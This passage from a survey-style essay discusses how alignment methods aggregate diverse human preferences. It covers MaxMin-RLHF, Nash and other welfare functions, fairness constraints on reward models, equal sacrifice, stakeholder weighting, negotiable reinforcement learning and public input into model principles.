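| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The MaxMin models seem to have been trained on evenly split data, so the 1:1 column is the best comparison. The first group gained 1 or 2 points over that column, and the second gained between 2 and 8. The majority lost very little, doing better under pooled training in only three of twelve comparisons across all the ratios tested, and by about a point at most. But the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the judges and scored the results.

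Training a separate reward model for each group also requires enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, the case it is meant to help. Their alternative learns the traits that groups' labels have in common, so a small group's reward model can learn from every group's data. They report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's.

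### Separating the rewards from the welfare function

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, learn each party's rewards first and leave the choice of criterion open. (A party can be a person or a group.) Their criteria all come from one family,

$$W_\alpha(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\,\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,$$

where $v_m$ is the average reward of party $m$ under the policy and $M$ is the number of parties. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the utilitarian average. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to parties with low rewards. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, and as $\alpha$ falls without limit it approaches the minimum. In the running example, A comes first at $\alpha = 1$, but B overtakes it once $\alpha$ drops below about 0.69.

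Zhong and colleagues note that Bakker and colleagues had already used this family in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards consensus among people who disagree.

To learn the rewards, Zhong and colleagues assume that all parties judge responses by a few shared features but weight them differently. Everyone's data helps to identify the features, so each party's own data only has to determine its weights. To allow for uncertainty in the learned rewards, they score each policy under the least favourable rewards that fit the comparisons and pick the policy with the highest score. They prove that this policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per party. The rate is the same whether welfare is measured by the average, the geometric mean or the minimum, so under these assumptions a developer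 can't justify choosing one over another by saying that it is easier to learn.

The geometric mean needs positive numbers, so they add a constant to every reward. The constant doesn't affect the fit to the comparisons, but they acknowledge that it can change which policy is best. In the running example, Nash welfare ranks B first, since $10 \times 10$ is more than $21 \times 2$ or $13 \times 6$. If everyone's utilities were 20 higher, A would come first, by 902 to 900. The larger the constant, the closer Nash welfare comes to the utilitarian ranking. So when a developer adopts Nash welfare as a compromise between efficiency and equality, the balance between the two depends on the constant.

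They tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, where half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. It came closer to the best Nash welfare than pooled training did at every sample size. Neither more data nor equal weight for each party closed the gap for pooled training, because one reward model couldn't represent three clusters that disagreed. The Nash policy also came closer than ordinary pooled training to the best average and the best minimum, but these measures can't show whether any single party did worse than under pooled training. The parties were also artificial, and the only choices were among nine actions in three situations.

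### Three welfare functions on one task

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) compared the sum, the product and the minimum on a restless bandit problem, in which a planner repeatedly hands out a limited resource among people whose situations change whether or not they receive it. The data came from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers weekly health messages and phones some of them to keep them listening. Each simulation had 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The women's features and past listening were real, but the effects of the calls were synthetic.

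A health worker might ask the planner to prioritise older women and women with low incomes, two groups that may not be the same. A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions in code. A simulator then estimates how much each candidate would help each group, as a percentage change from the default policy, and a welfare function selects one.

All three welfare functions did better than letting the language model choose, on both the total improvement and the smaller of the two improvements. When the language model chose, it sometimes picked a reward function that was worse for both groups than another on the list. Which of the three functions was used mattered less than using one at all. The sum and the minimum differed greatly in total improvement but much less in the smaller improvement, although the minimum did give more balanced results in individual cases. The product, the compromise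 criterion, did slightly worse here than the sum on every relevant measure.

Prioritising some women can also take calls away from women whom the request doesn't mention. To limit this, Verma and colleagues added an objective for each unmentioned feature, which was to change the distribution of utility across that feature as little as possible. The average unintended shift fell from 0.316 to 0.099, and the prioritised groups' combined improvement rose from 13.1% to 15.4%. When the language model received the same extra instructions in its prompt and made the choice itself, the shift barely changed and the prioritised groups' improvement disappeared.

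The simulator's estimates are noisy, but Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors cause only a limited loss of welfare. If every score lies between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its true value, the chosen function loses at most 19% of the best available welfare.

### Equal accuracy and equal scores

The methods in this group leave the conflict between stakeholders' interests alone and try to make the model's errors or scores more even. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, state the aim clearly. People may want different things, and the model should predict each person's choices equally well. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, a standard reward model predicted 65% of choices correctly for users with more than 20 test comparisons, but the best- and worst-predicted users were 92 percentage points apart. (With so few comparisons for some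 users, part of that spread is chance.)

They also found that errors can become more equal because the model gets worse. In a dataset of joke ratings, they rescaled people's scores with a method designed to preserve unanimous preferences. The worst-predicted fifth of people had 4.8 times the error of the best-predicted fifth under ordinary scaling, and 2.8 times under the new method. But average squared error rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted person grew from 0.76 to 2.19. Some of the rise may come from the change of scale. A ratio of errors can't show whether predictions improved for anyone.

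#### Constraints on demographic groups

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces Faro, a method that puts fairness constraints on the reward model. For each demographic group, Faro calculates the average probability that the reward model assigns to the response the judges preferred. Its version of demographic parity requires these averages to be almost equal. A second constraint applies a similar requirement separately to pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly, and a third applies one within each level of a permitted attribute such as age.

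Training minimises the ordinary reward-model loss plus a penalty for each constraint, and the penalty's weight rises while the model violates the constraint. Comparing every group with one reference group keeps the number of constraints manageable. Two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference group can be at most 0.04 apart.

A model satisfies a constraint like this equally well whether it predicts both groups with 80% confidence or both with 60%. Only the ordinary loss favours 80%. Similarly, a penalty on gaps in utility doesn't discourage levelling down unless the objective also includes the sum of utilities.

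BBQ tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, meaning it doesn't give enough information to answer. Adding a demographic parity constraint to the training objective lowered the bias score of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Across three models and three constraints, bias on ambiguous questions fell in every case, and changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4.

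The comparison was with the original language models, though, not with a reward model trained on the same data without constraints, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints. The main tests also used the reward model to pick or rerank answers instead of training a policy on it. Choi and colleagues prove that a policy's disparity can exceed its starting model's by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the policy's drift. But disparities here can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no protection once the drift reaches 0.5.

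#### Rewards as a resource to share out

In economics, "resource allocation" usually means dividing something among people. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, instead divide reward among pieces of data, such as long and short answers, or comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison $i$, let $a_i$ be the preferred response's lead in reward over the other response. They maximise

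$$U + \alpha F, \qquad U = \text{average of } \log \sigma(a_i), \qquad F = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

$U$ is the usual measure of fit, and $F$, one of several fairness measures they tried, is highest when all the leads are equal. They typically set $\alpha$ to 0.1 in their experiments.

With two comparisons, leads of 3 and 3 give a total score of 0.151, while leads of 3 and 9 give 0.136. The second pair fits better and neither lead is smaller, but its score is lower. Gap penalties produce the same pattern when they violate the Pareto principle. This treats nobody unfairly here, because the entries are comparisons, not people, but the formula would behave the same way if a developer applied it to stakeholders' utilities.

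A second version multiplies $U$ by $F^\gamma$. Because $U$ is always negative, the formula as written rewards equality only if $\gamma$ is negative. The experiments presumably used a negative $\gamma$ or an equivalent adjustment, since the resulting rewards were more even.

The fairness terms had little effect on average accuracy. On the benchmark Reward Bench, the ordinary reward model averaged 78.1%, the additive version 78.4% and the multiplicative version 77.5%, although the multiplicative version lost almost 4 points on difficult chat questions. When Ouyang and colleagues added the fairness terms to direct preference optimisation for a LLaMA3 model, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 16.7% to 20.5% with the additive version and 21.1% with the multiplicative one. Performance fell again when $\alpha$ was too large.

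Ouyang and colleagues were motivated partly by the fact that an ordinary reward model scores answers about helpfulness much higher than answers about harmlessness. In theory this gap needn't distort the policy, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores. It could matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to select training samples. Ouyang and colleagues also report that fairer reward models picked better answers when choosing among the same number of samples from a LLaMA3 model.

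### How close does any method come to equal sacrifice?

No experiment seems to have trained a language model on equal sacrifice itself, although a limited search of such a fast-growing literature could easily miss one. The closest idea is to minimise the largest alignment gap:

$$\min_\pi \max_u \,\big[F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi)\big].$$

If each group's benchmark is the best result it could have had alone, its alignment gap equals its sacrifice. Chakraborty and colleagues use the gap to diagnose the problem with pooled training, but they then train the model to raise the lowest group reward rather than to shrink the largest gap.

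Training on the gap would fix one weakness of their method by removing the need for the groups' rewards to share a zero point, since a gap is a difference. The rewards would still need a common unit.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that trains a policy directly on comparisons and minimises the loss of the group with the largest loss. Loss measures how badly the policy fits a group's choices. The policy also receives a group label, so it can answer different groups differently. The groups therefore compete mainly over how well the policy fits them, and less over a single shared answer. A variant balances the worst group's loss against the average.

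*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the largest loss is a poor guide to which group sacrifices most, because a group with a smaller loss can be much further from the lowest loss it could reach. Suppose one group labels so inconsistently that its loss is 0.65 and could never go below 0.64, while another has a loss of 0.50 that could fall to 0.20. Minimizing the largest loss would focus training on the first group, which has almost nothing to gain. Minimizing the largest shortfall, meaning the gap between a group's current loss and its lowest possible loss, would focus training on the second.

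*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* instead compares each group's welfare with its own benchmark, the best feasible lottery over responses for that group. But distortion, as defined earlier, is a ratio of utilities, so it depends on where zero is set. A guarantee for each group also doesn't require the groups to fall equally short of their benchmarks.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) lets the developer set benchmarks directly. Each group has a target set of acceptable results on several shared objectives, and one version of the method minimises a weighted sum of the squared distances between the policy's results and these sets. These squared distances closely resemble the squared shortfalls in Weinzierl's loss. Whether the method represents equal sacrifice depends on the targets. It is close to Weinzierl's method if the targets come from lowering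 everyone's benchmark by the same amount. But if each group states what it would accept, a group with high demands gets more.

Even with the right benchmark, minimising the largest sacrifice is different from equalising sacrifices. With the running example's fixed benchmarks, the largest sacrifice is 6 under A, 10 under B, 7 under C and 8 under D, so A ranks first, whereas D ranks first under the equal-sacrifice criterion. Minimising the largest sacrifice is the safer training objective because it never favours an option merely for making the better-off stakeholder worse off. But someone who thinks equal burdens matter in themselves would say that it omits the main consideration.

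The benchmark also depends on which policies are possible, so a better starting model could shift the compromise between groups, much as option E did earlier. A developer can avoid such shifts during a run by first training a separate benchmark model for each group and keeping those models' scores fixed, but this requires extra training.

The egalitarian version of Verma and colleagues' method is the closest thing to a direct test. They score each prioritised group by its percentage improvement over the default policy, so choosing the reward function with the highest minimum score amounts to minimising the largest proportional sacrifice from a fixed benchmark. This version produced much less total improvement than maximising the sum of the scores. However, it chose among only 20 ready-made reward functions and counted only the groups named in the request.

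### Checks for inconsistency

Pareto violations received the most attention. Zhong and colleagues prove that their Nash policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deterministic policy leaves every party at least as well off and raises some party's average reward by more than a small percentage. That percentage shrinks with more data, but the guarantee weakens as the number of parties grows. Verma and colleagues looked for dominated choices and found them in the system they were trying to improve. Choi and colleagues' Pareto frontier is between prediction error and disparity, so a point on it could still be worse for everyone than some other policy.

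Zhong and colleagues are also the only ones to deal with cycles, specifically cycles in people's preferences. If the parties' combined choices form a cycle, the method, like Nash learning, looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats more than half the time. For a cycle of three responses with equally strong majorities, it would produce each response a third of the time. The method doesn't test whether a mixture of fairness criteria has a cycle. Most of the other objectives assign each policy a single number, so they can't produce a cycle once the rewards and benchmarks are fixed.

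None of these experiments tested for menu dependence, although Verma and colleagues' method for limiting unintended shifts is vulnerable to it. The method rescales the shift scores so that the worst candidate on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them to the prioritised groups' scores. In this invented example, candidate Z is available only in the last column.

| Candidate | Improvement for prioritised group | Unintended shift | Total score without Z | Total score with Z |
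|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Z | 0.00 | 1.1 | – | 0.00 |

Z is the worst candidate on both measures, but adding it changes the winner from Y to X, because the difference between X and Y looks trivial next to Z's much larger shift. Since a language model writes the candidates, one bad piece of code could decide which women get a phone call. A developer could easily check for this by removing each losing candidate in turn and repeating the selection, or avoid it by fixing the scale before seeing the candidates.

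## How should stakeholders' values be weighted?

Even if a developer fixes every stakeholder's utility scale in advance, the choice of scales partly determines the weights. In a sum, doubling one stakeholder's utilities has the same effect as counting that stakeholder twice. "Everyone counts equally" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody defines one unit of utility for each stakeholder.

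As earlier sections explained, comparisons of outputs don't fix the scales, but collecting more information from each person helps with part of the problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which two comparisons per person were enough, under mild conditions, to recover the distribution of preference types. How long people take to answer can also help indicate how much they care.

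But these methods estimate strength of preference only on a scale set by the assumed choice model, so people who label carefully can still appear to have stronger preferences than they do.

### Four ways to count two people equally

The table shows four ways to scale the two stakeholders' utilities in the running example before adding them with equal weights. The second column shows how much one original unit of the second stakeholder's utility counts in the sum, relative to one of the first's.

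| Scaling | Relative value of a unit | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 23 | 20 | 19 | A-B-C |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 1.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | A and B tie, then C |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.22 | −0.36 | B-A-C |
| Share of the benchmark | 2.50 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 1.40 | B-C-A |

Each row counts the stakeholders equally in some sense, but A comes first in one row and last in another.

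Scaling utilities from 0 to 1 prevents stakeholders from gaining influence just by reporting larger numbers, but it creates menu dependence, meaning that the ranking of two options can change when another option is added. If we add option D, with utilities (12, 0), the second stakeholder's range widens and A beats B by 1.2 to 1. If we instead add an option with utilities (0, 6), the first stakeholder's range widens and B beats A by 1.48 to 1. Neither addition is a serious candidate, because C is at least as good for both stakeholders.

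Standardising by spread has a different weakness, because adding copies of an existing option changes the standard deviation even though it leaves everyone's best and worst results the same. Listing B twice makes A the narrow winner. This matters for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for reward-model training that weights each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other response, so near-copies split one weight among them. The developer still has to decide which responses count as close.

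The simplest protection is to choose a broad reference set of prompts and responses before training and measure everyone's range or spread on that set alone. Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1, as Gölz and colleagues did to measure lost welfare, is not enough, because someone whose utilities run only from 0 to 0.1 satisfies the assumption but has a tenth of the influence of someone who uses the whole range.

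Nash welfare, the product of utilities, avoids the problem of units. Doubling one stakeholder's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking at B-C-A. But the product requires a meaningful zero for each person, and it ignores how much each person has at stake, which a developer may want to consider. A 10% gain to someone with little at stake counts the same as a 10% gain to someone whose livelihood depends on the answer.

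### One person, one weight

The argument for equal weights is that if a model affects everyone in a population, nobody in it has an obvious right to more influence than anyone else. Social choice theorists call the corresponding condition anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. It rules out every form of weighted voting. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) leave open whether this democratic norm carries over to AI development.

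The main worry is that equal weights can hide differences in how much people have at stake. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer response X by 1 unit and 40% prefer Y by 3. If we scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 over just these two responses, each person's preference counts as one vote and X wins, even though the minority cares three times as much.

A defender of equal weights can answer that each person's utilities should be scaled across many questions. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about two questions. The first matters 9 units to Ann and 1 to Bob, and the second matters 1 to Ann and 9 to Bob. Scaling each question separately produces two ties. Scaling across both questions lets Ann get her way on the first and Bob on the second, and they still have equal total influence.

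This reply works well for people who care about different things, but it doesn't help someone who has more at stake than others on nearly every question, such as a patient who relies on a medical assistant that other people consult out of curiosity. Giving that patient more influence requires unequal weights.

### Equal weight for each group

Some people propose counting groups equally instead, mainly because small groups can otherwise be outvoted every time. For example, speakers of a minority language who make up 10% of users could be outvoted on how the model writes that language, even though most other users have no strong view on it.

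If a population is split 90–10 between two groups, weighting the groups equally gives each member of the minority nine times the influence of each member of the majority. The weights also depend on how the developer defines the groups, so any group could gain influence by being counted as two. For example, if the developer divides the majority into two regional groups, the minority's share of the weight falls from a half to a third, although nobody's preferences have changed.

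Some arguments for group weights are arguments for correcting an unrepresentative sample. If a group makes up 30% of users but supplies 10% of the labels, the developer can give each of its labels a weight of 3 and each other label a weight of 0.78. The developer can thus restore equal weight per person without deciding whether groups deserve equal influence.

When a minority would be small even in a perfectly representative sample, limiting the harm to it may address the concern better than giving it a larger weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training methods that maximise a weighted sum of welfare while keeping the harm to any person or group within a set limit. They measure harm against a model that chooses at random. A special case of their approach protects the worst-off person as far as possible.

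In the running example, a random choice among A, B and C gives the two stakeholders average utilities of 14.67 and 6. A leaves the second stakeholder 4 below their average, B leaves the first 4.67 below, and C leaves the first 1.67 below. If the model must always give one response and no stakeholder may fall more than 2 below their average, only C is allowed. If the limit is 4, A is also allowed and has higher total welfare than C. The limit protects a minority on the questions that hurt it and gives it no extra influence elsewhere. However, A is exactly at the limit of 4, so a small error in the second stakeholder's estimated utility could rule it out.

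### Weight by what is at stake

Utilitarians don't need a separate argument for weighting by stakes, because a sum of utilities on a common scale already does it. There is also an argument from fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, holds that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength.

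The two arguments can lead to different models. In the example with X and Y, the claims for X add up to 0.6 and those for Y to 1.2. Maximising the sum means giving Y every time. Respecting the claims in proportion could mean giving Y two-thirds of the time and X one-third, so that the weaker claims also affect the outcome. That lottery lowers average utility by 0.2.

In practice, weighting by stakes gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Two judges rate a response 6, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third judge reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to that judge's true rating. The median would prevent this because it stays at 6 either way. But it does so by ignoring how far the third judge's rating is from the others, and weighting by stakes depends on that kind of information. Wojtowicz and colleagues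 face the same tradeoff. One of their methods removes any reason to lie by reducing each person's preference on each question to a vote for one side.

Developers could estimate consequences directly instead of relying on self-reports. A wrong answer about a drug dose can cause an injury, for example, and developers can establish that without asking users how strongly they feel. This approach suits medical, legal and financial advice but is much less useful for tone, humour or politics, where people's feelings are most of what is at stake.

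A deeper objection to adding up stakeholders' feelings is that the total includes hostile ones. If someone intensely hates it when the model helps a religious minority, a plain sum gives that hatred its full weight. A theory of claims can exclude it, on the ground that nobody has a claim to other people being badly served. The developer then needs a list of legitimate claims and has to defend it to people who lose by it.

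### More weight for the worse off

A familiar argument for helping the worse off uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where you choose between systems knowing that you will be one of the people affected but not which one. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* turns this into a formula that ranks systems by the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person. Someone who receives a benefit $b$ has utility $b^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A lower $\alpha$ means greater risk aversion and gives more weight to people with small benefits.

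This argument supports giving priority to the worse off, but it doesn't justify maximin unless the imagined chooser is extremely cautious. One of the paper's examples compares a system that gives five people 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin favours the equal system because its minimum is 0.02 higher. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the unequal system has the higher expected utility, 0.996 against 0.894. If we extend the formula to negative values of $\alpha$, the equal system wins only when $\alpha$ is about −64 or lower.

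The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues from a theory of justice that AI systems subject to egalitarian norms must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes. He argues that this requires particular attention to the worst-off members of society.

A reward model measures how well an answer suits someone, so the "worst-off" user is the one whom the chatbot serves worst. That person may be rich, healthy and merely hard to please, and giving them more weight would not help the worst-off member of society. To do that, a developer needs data on income, health or disability, which many users would rather not give.

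The difficulty is smaller when a system has a large effect on people's lives. An assistant that helps people apply for housing benefit mostly affects people with little money, and a poor answer can make a bad situation much worse. The people it serves badly are therefore largely the same people who are badly off. For a general chatbot, the case for giving some groups extra weight is weaker, and a minimum quality of service for every group may be easier to defend.

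### Expertise and responsibility

Some judges know more than others. If a question has a correct answer, giving the better-informed more weight can help everyone, including those with less weight. Suppose several independent judges answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely at the outset, and a judge is right with probability $p$. The most accurate rule gives that judge's vote a weight of

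$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. With one expert and three laypeople, the weighted vote always follows the expert, so it is right 90% of the time. An equal vote, with ties settled by a coin flip, is right only 76% of the time. In a weighted vote, six laypeople who all agreed would outvote the expert.

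The formula assumes the judges make independent mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues note that some evaluators may influence others, so their answers shouldn't count as fully separate evidence. They also cite a large literature on the accuracy of broad groups, which are less likely to miss something important.

The argument doesn't extend to conflicts of interest. A doctor knows more than a patient about a drug's side effects, but has no special knowledge of how much the patient minds them. There is also no answer key from which to estimate $p$. Developers can have experts check facts and everyone affected judge tradeoffs. This division is hard to make with a single comparison, because a judge who prefers one medical answer to another may be reacting to its accuracy, caution or tone. Asking about each separately would make the division possible.

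A hospital that is legally liable for what its assistant tells patients has a reason to set limits on that advice. These limits are better expressed as constraints than as a large weight on the hospital's preferences, because a large weight would also give the hospital extra influence over matters it isn't responsible for. Patients bear the consequences of the advice, so they can fairly object if the constraints mainly protect the hospital.

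### When parties expect different things

Stakeholders may disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports a fixed weighted sum, assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) drops that assumption and finds that the weights have to change over time.

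In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split.

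No fixed weights produce this plan. Whatever colour it sees, a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her share is below one-third, and splits the cake if her share is between the two. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that breaking ties by colour doesn't help, and that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

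The general result concerns policies that are Pareto optimal when each party judges by its own beliefs. Such a policy must give party $j$ a weight, after some observations, of

$$w_j \propto w_j^{0} \times P_j(\text{observations}),$$

where $w_j^0$ is the starting weight and $P_j$ is the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the agent has seen, given its actions. If Alice and Bob start equal, a red cake raises Alice's share of the weight to 0.9, and she gets everything. If each had been only 60% sure, it would rise to 0.6 and the robot would still split the cake. That is the right result, since a bet would then be worth only 18 to each of them.

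Desai and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid. One party believed the agent's moves always worked, and the other believed they failed 20% of the time. Each wanted the agent to reach a different goal. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. After eight successful moves, the second party's weight had fallen about sixfold relative to the first's, and the agent turned towards the first party's goal. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first party's weight dropped to zero because that party had considered failure impossible.

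The second party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned round. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. So an agreement that looks good to both parties at the start may need some way to keep the losing party from leaving.

#### Should unanimous approval of a bet count?

Alice and Bob both approve of the bet, but only because each uses a forecast that the other rejects. Whatever the true probability of red, one of them gets the whole cake, so their utilities add up to 30. An even split gives a total of 40. Anyone who assigns a single probability to red and cares about the total will conclude that the bet lowers it by 10.

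How much this matters depends on whose decision it is. Two companies or governments that share control of a system may insist on their own forecasts, and refusing the bet could lose the agreement if one of them could get a better deal elsewhere. A developer choosing weights for the public has much less reason to honour such bets. People who believe a false rumour about a vaccine would lose influence over their own medical advice every time the evidence went against them, and being misinformed is a strange reason for giving their welfare less weight.

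Critch acknowledges three limits of the theory. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it doesn't cover people who would change their minds if they shared what they knew. The parties may also misreport their beliefs or overstate how well they could do without an agreement. Finally, the theory doesn't determine what the starting weights should be, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal.

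### Leaving the weights to a fair procedure

People disagree about all these answers, which suggests looking for a fair way to decide instead of one correct formula. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that AI systems should be aligned with principles that result from fair processes. It criticises two common targets, following people's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, as incomplete and badly justified. Neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties in different settings, the paper argues, and neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects, who may hold quite different values.

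This is a strong argument against developers choosing weights privately and calling them neutral. People may find even reasonable weights hard to accept if they had no say in them and can't find out what they are.

Any procedure for combining stakeholders' values needs rules, and those rules contain weights. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three respected voting rules applied to the same rankings each put a different option first. One rule awards points for rank, another eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and the third sets aside the narrowest majority in a cycle. Whoever selects the voting rule, the participants or the questions therefore has some control over the result.

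Defenders can reply that a procedure can be fair without being neutral between all outcomes. It can be public, open to everyone affected and easy to revise, and people often accept a result they dislike from a process they consider fair. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer could set up such a process by selecting a representative citizens' assembly, letting stakeholders elect representatives, or letting people delegate their say to someone they trust.

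The procedure also has to produce something a developer can train on. Suppose an assembly agrees that a model should be helpful, avoid harm and treat groups evenly. Those principles sometimes conflict, and the training method will resolve the conflicts even if the assembly never discussed them. The assembly could instead judge concrete options, such as A, B and C, and the developer could calculate the weights from its answers, as suggested earlier for Weinzierl's loss function.

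### What people endorse, and whether that settles it

Public opinion offers some support for mixed criteria, as nearly half of the respondents to Weinzierl's tax survey ranked a mixture first. Experiments on the veil of ignorance offer more support for prioritising the worst-off. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. People who didn't know their position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to prioritise the worst-off than people who did. This is evidence that self-interest affects which principle people favour, but their choice of a principle for one assistant in an experiment doesn't show what weights they would accept for a general-purpose model.

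AI developers have also asked the public directly. In Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic exercise cited by Conitzer and colleagues, members of the public voted on principles for a language model. The method builds on constitutional AI, in which a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and to judge which of two answers is better. Conitzer and colleagues contrast such exercises with the original list used in constitutional AI, which its creators described as fairly ad hoc.

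A vote on principles determines what goes on the list but may leave the weights open. In the revision stage of constitutional AI, the developer repeatedly draws a principle from the list and asks the model to revise its answer to follow it. If the list contains three differently worded principles about avoiding harm and one about being helpful, and every principle is equally likely to be drawn, harm comes up three times as often as helpfulness, though the public may have wanted the two aims to count equally. As with copies of response B, the number of versions affects the result. A developer who holds such a vote should decide how to group similar principles and ask participants about conflicts between them.

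If a large and representative majority endorsed a particular mixture of fairness criteria, that would be a good reason to take the mixture seriously, but it would not be enough to justify training on it. The endorsement would matter because people have to live with the model's decisions and their considered judgements are some of the best evidence available about fairness.

People can endorse a formula without seeing what it implies. Many would approve of penalising unequal sacrifices, but fewer would approve of ranking D, with utilities (12, 0), above C, with (13, 6). If the formula ranks them this way, the developer should show the participants this example before relying on their approval.

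A majority can also endorse weights that put most of the burden on a minority. Using a poll to defend those weights is partly circular, because giving each respondent one vote already assumes part of an answer to how people should be weighted. Nor can a majority waive other people's claims by approving the weights. A developer might therefore use public opinion to decide how much total welfare to give up for more equal sacrifice, while keeping a limit on harm that no majority can remove.

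Correcting public opinion also has risks. People's answers vary with wording and order, and people may become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences. Conitzer and colleagues warn that adjusting for such effects to recover what people "really" value could discard useful information, and that someone could abuse the adjustment to get rid of inconvenient feedback. Explaining the difficulty to participants and asking them again is slower but leaves the decision with them.

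### Who is left out

All these methods give weight only to people who appear in the data or whom somebody represents. Conitzer and colleagues write that judges for language models usually come from online labour markets such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or from data-labelling companies such as Scale AI. People on these platforms have internet access, speak a language the company needs and are willing to do the work for the pay. User feedback adds a wider range of people, but heavy users supply more of it, and people who tried the model and disliked it may supply none.

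Many people affected by a model never use it. A landlord may ask an assistant to write an eviction letter, and a manager may ask it to compare job applicants. The tenant and the applicants have a great deal at stake, but only the landlord and the manager rate the answers. Weighting all users equally still leaves out the tenant and the applicants. Conitzer and colleagues start instead with everyone a system will affect, and suggest that others may have to speak for small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to collect.

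Statistical weighting can partly correct for a group's underrepresentation, but only if the group supplied some labels. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the people affected but supplied 10 of 1,000 labels. To restore its share, the developer has to give each of its labels a weight of 20, so a few careless answers can change the result. By a standard measure, the weighted data are then about as informative as 215 equally weighted labels.

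Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, then averaging its predictions over a sample that represents everyone affected. This lets the developer choose the weights openly after collecting the data. But they expect the predictions to work only for people similar to those who supplied the training data. The method is therefore least reliable for people the training data left out, and a developer would have to recruit some of them to find out how wrong the predictions are.

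Separate models for different groups would avoid some of these conflicts. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. This approach works for matters of style and many private requests, but not for the landlord and the tenant. Even if each had a model that served them well, they would still have opposing interests in the contents of the same letter.
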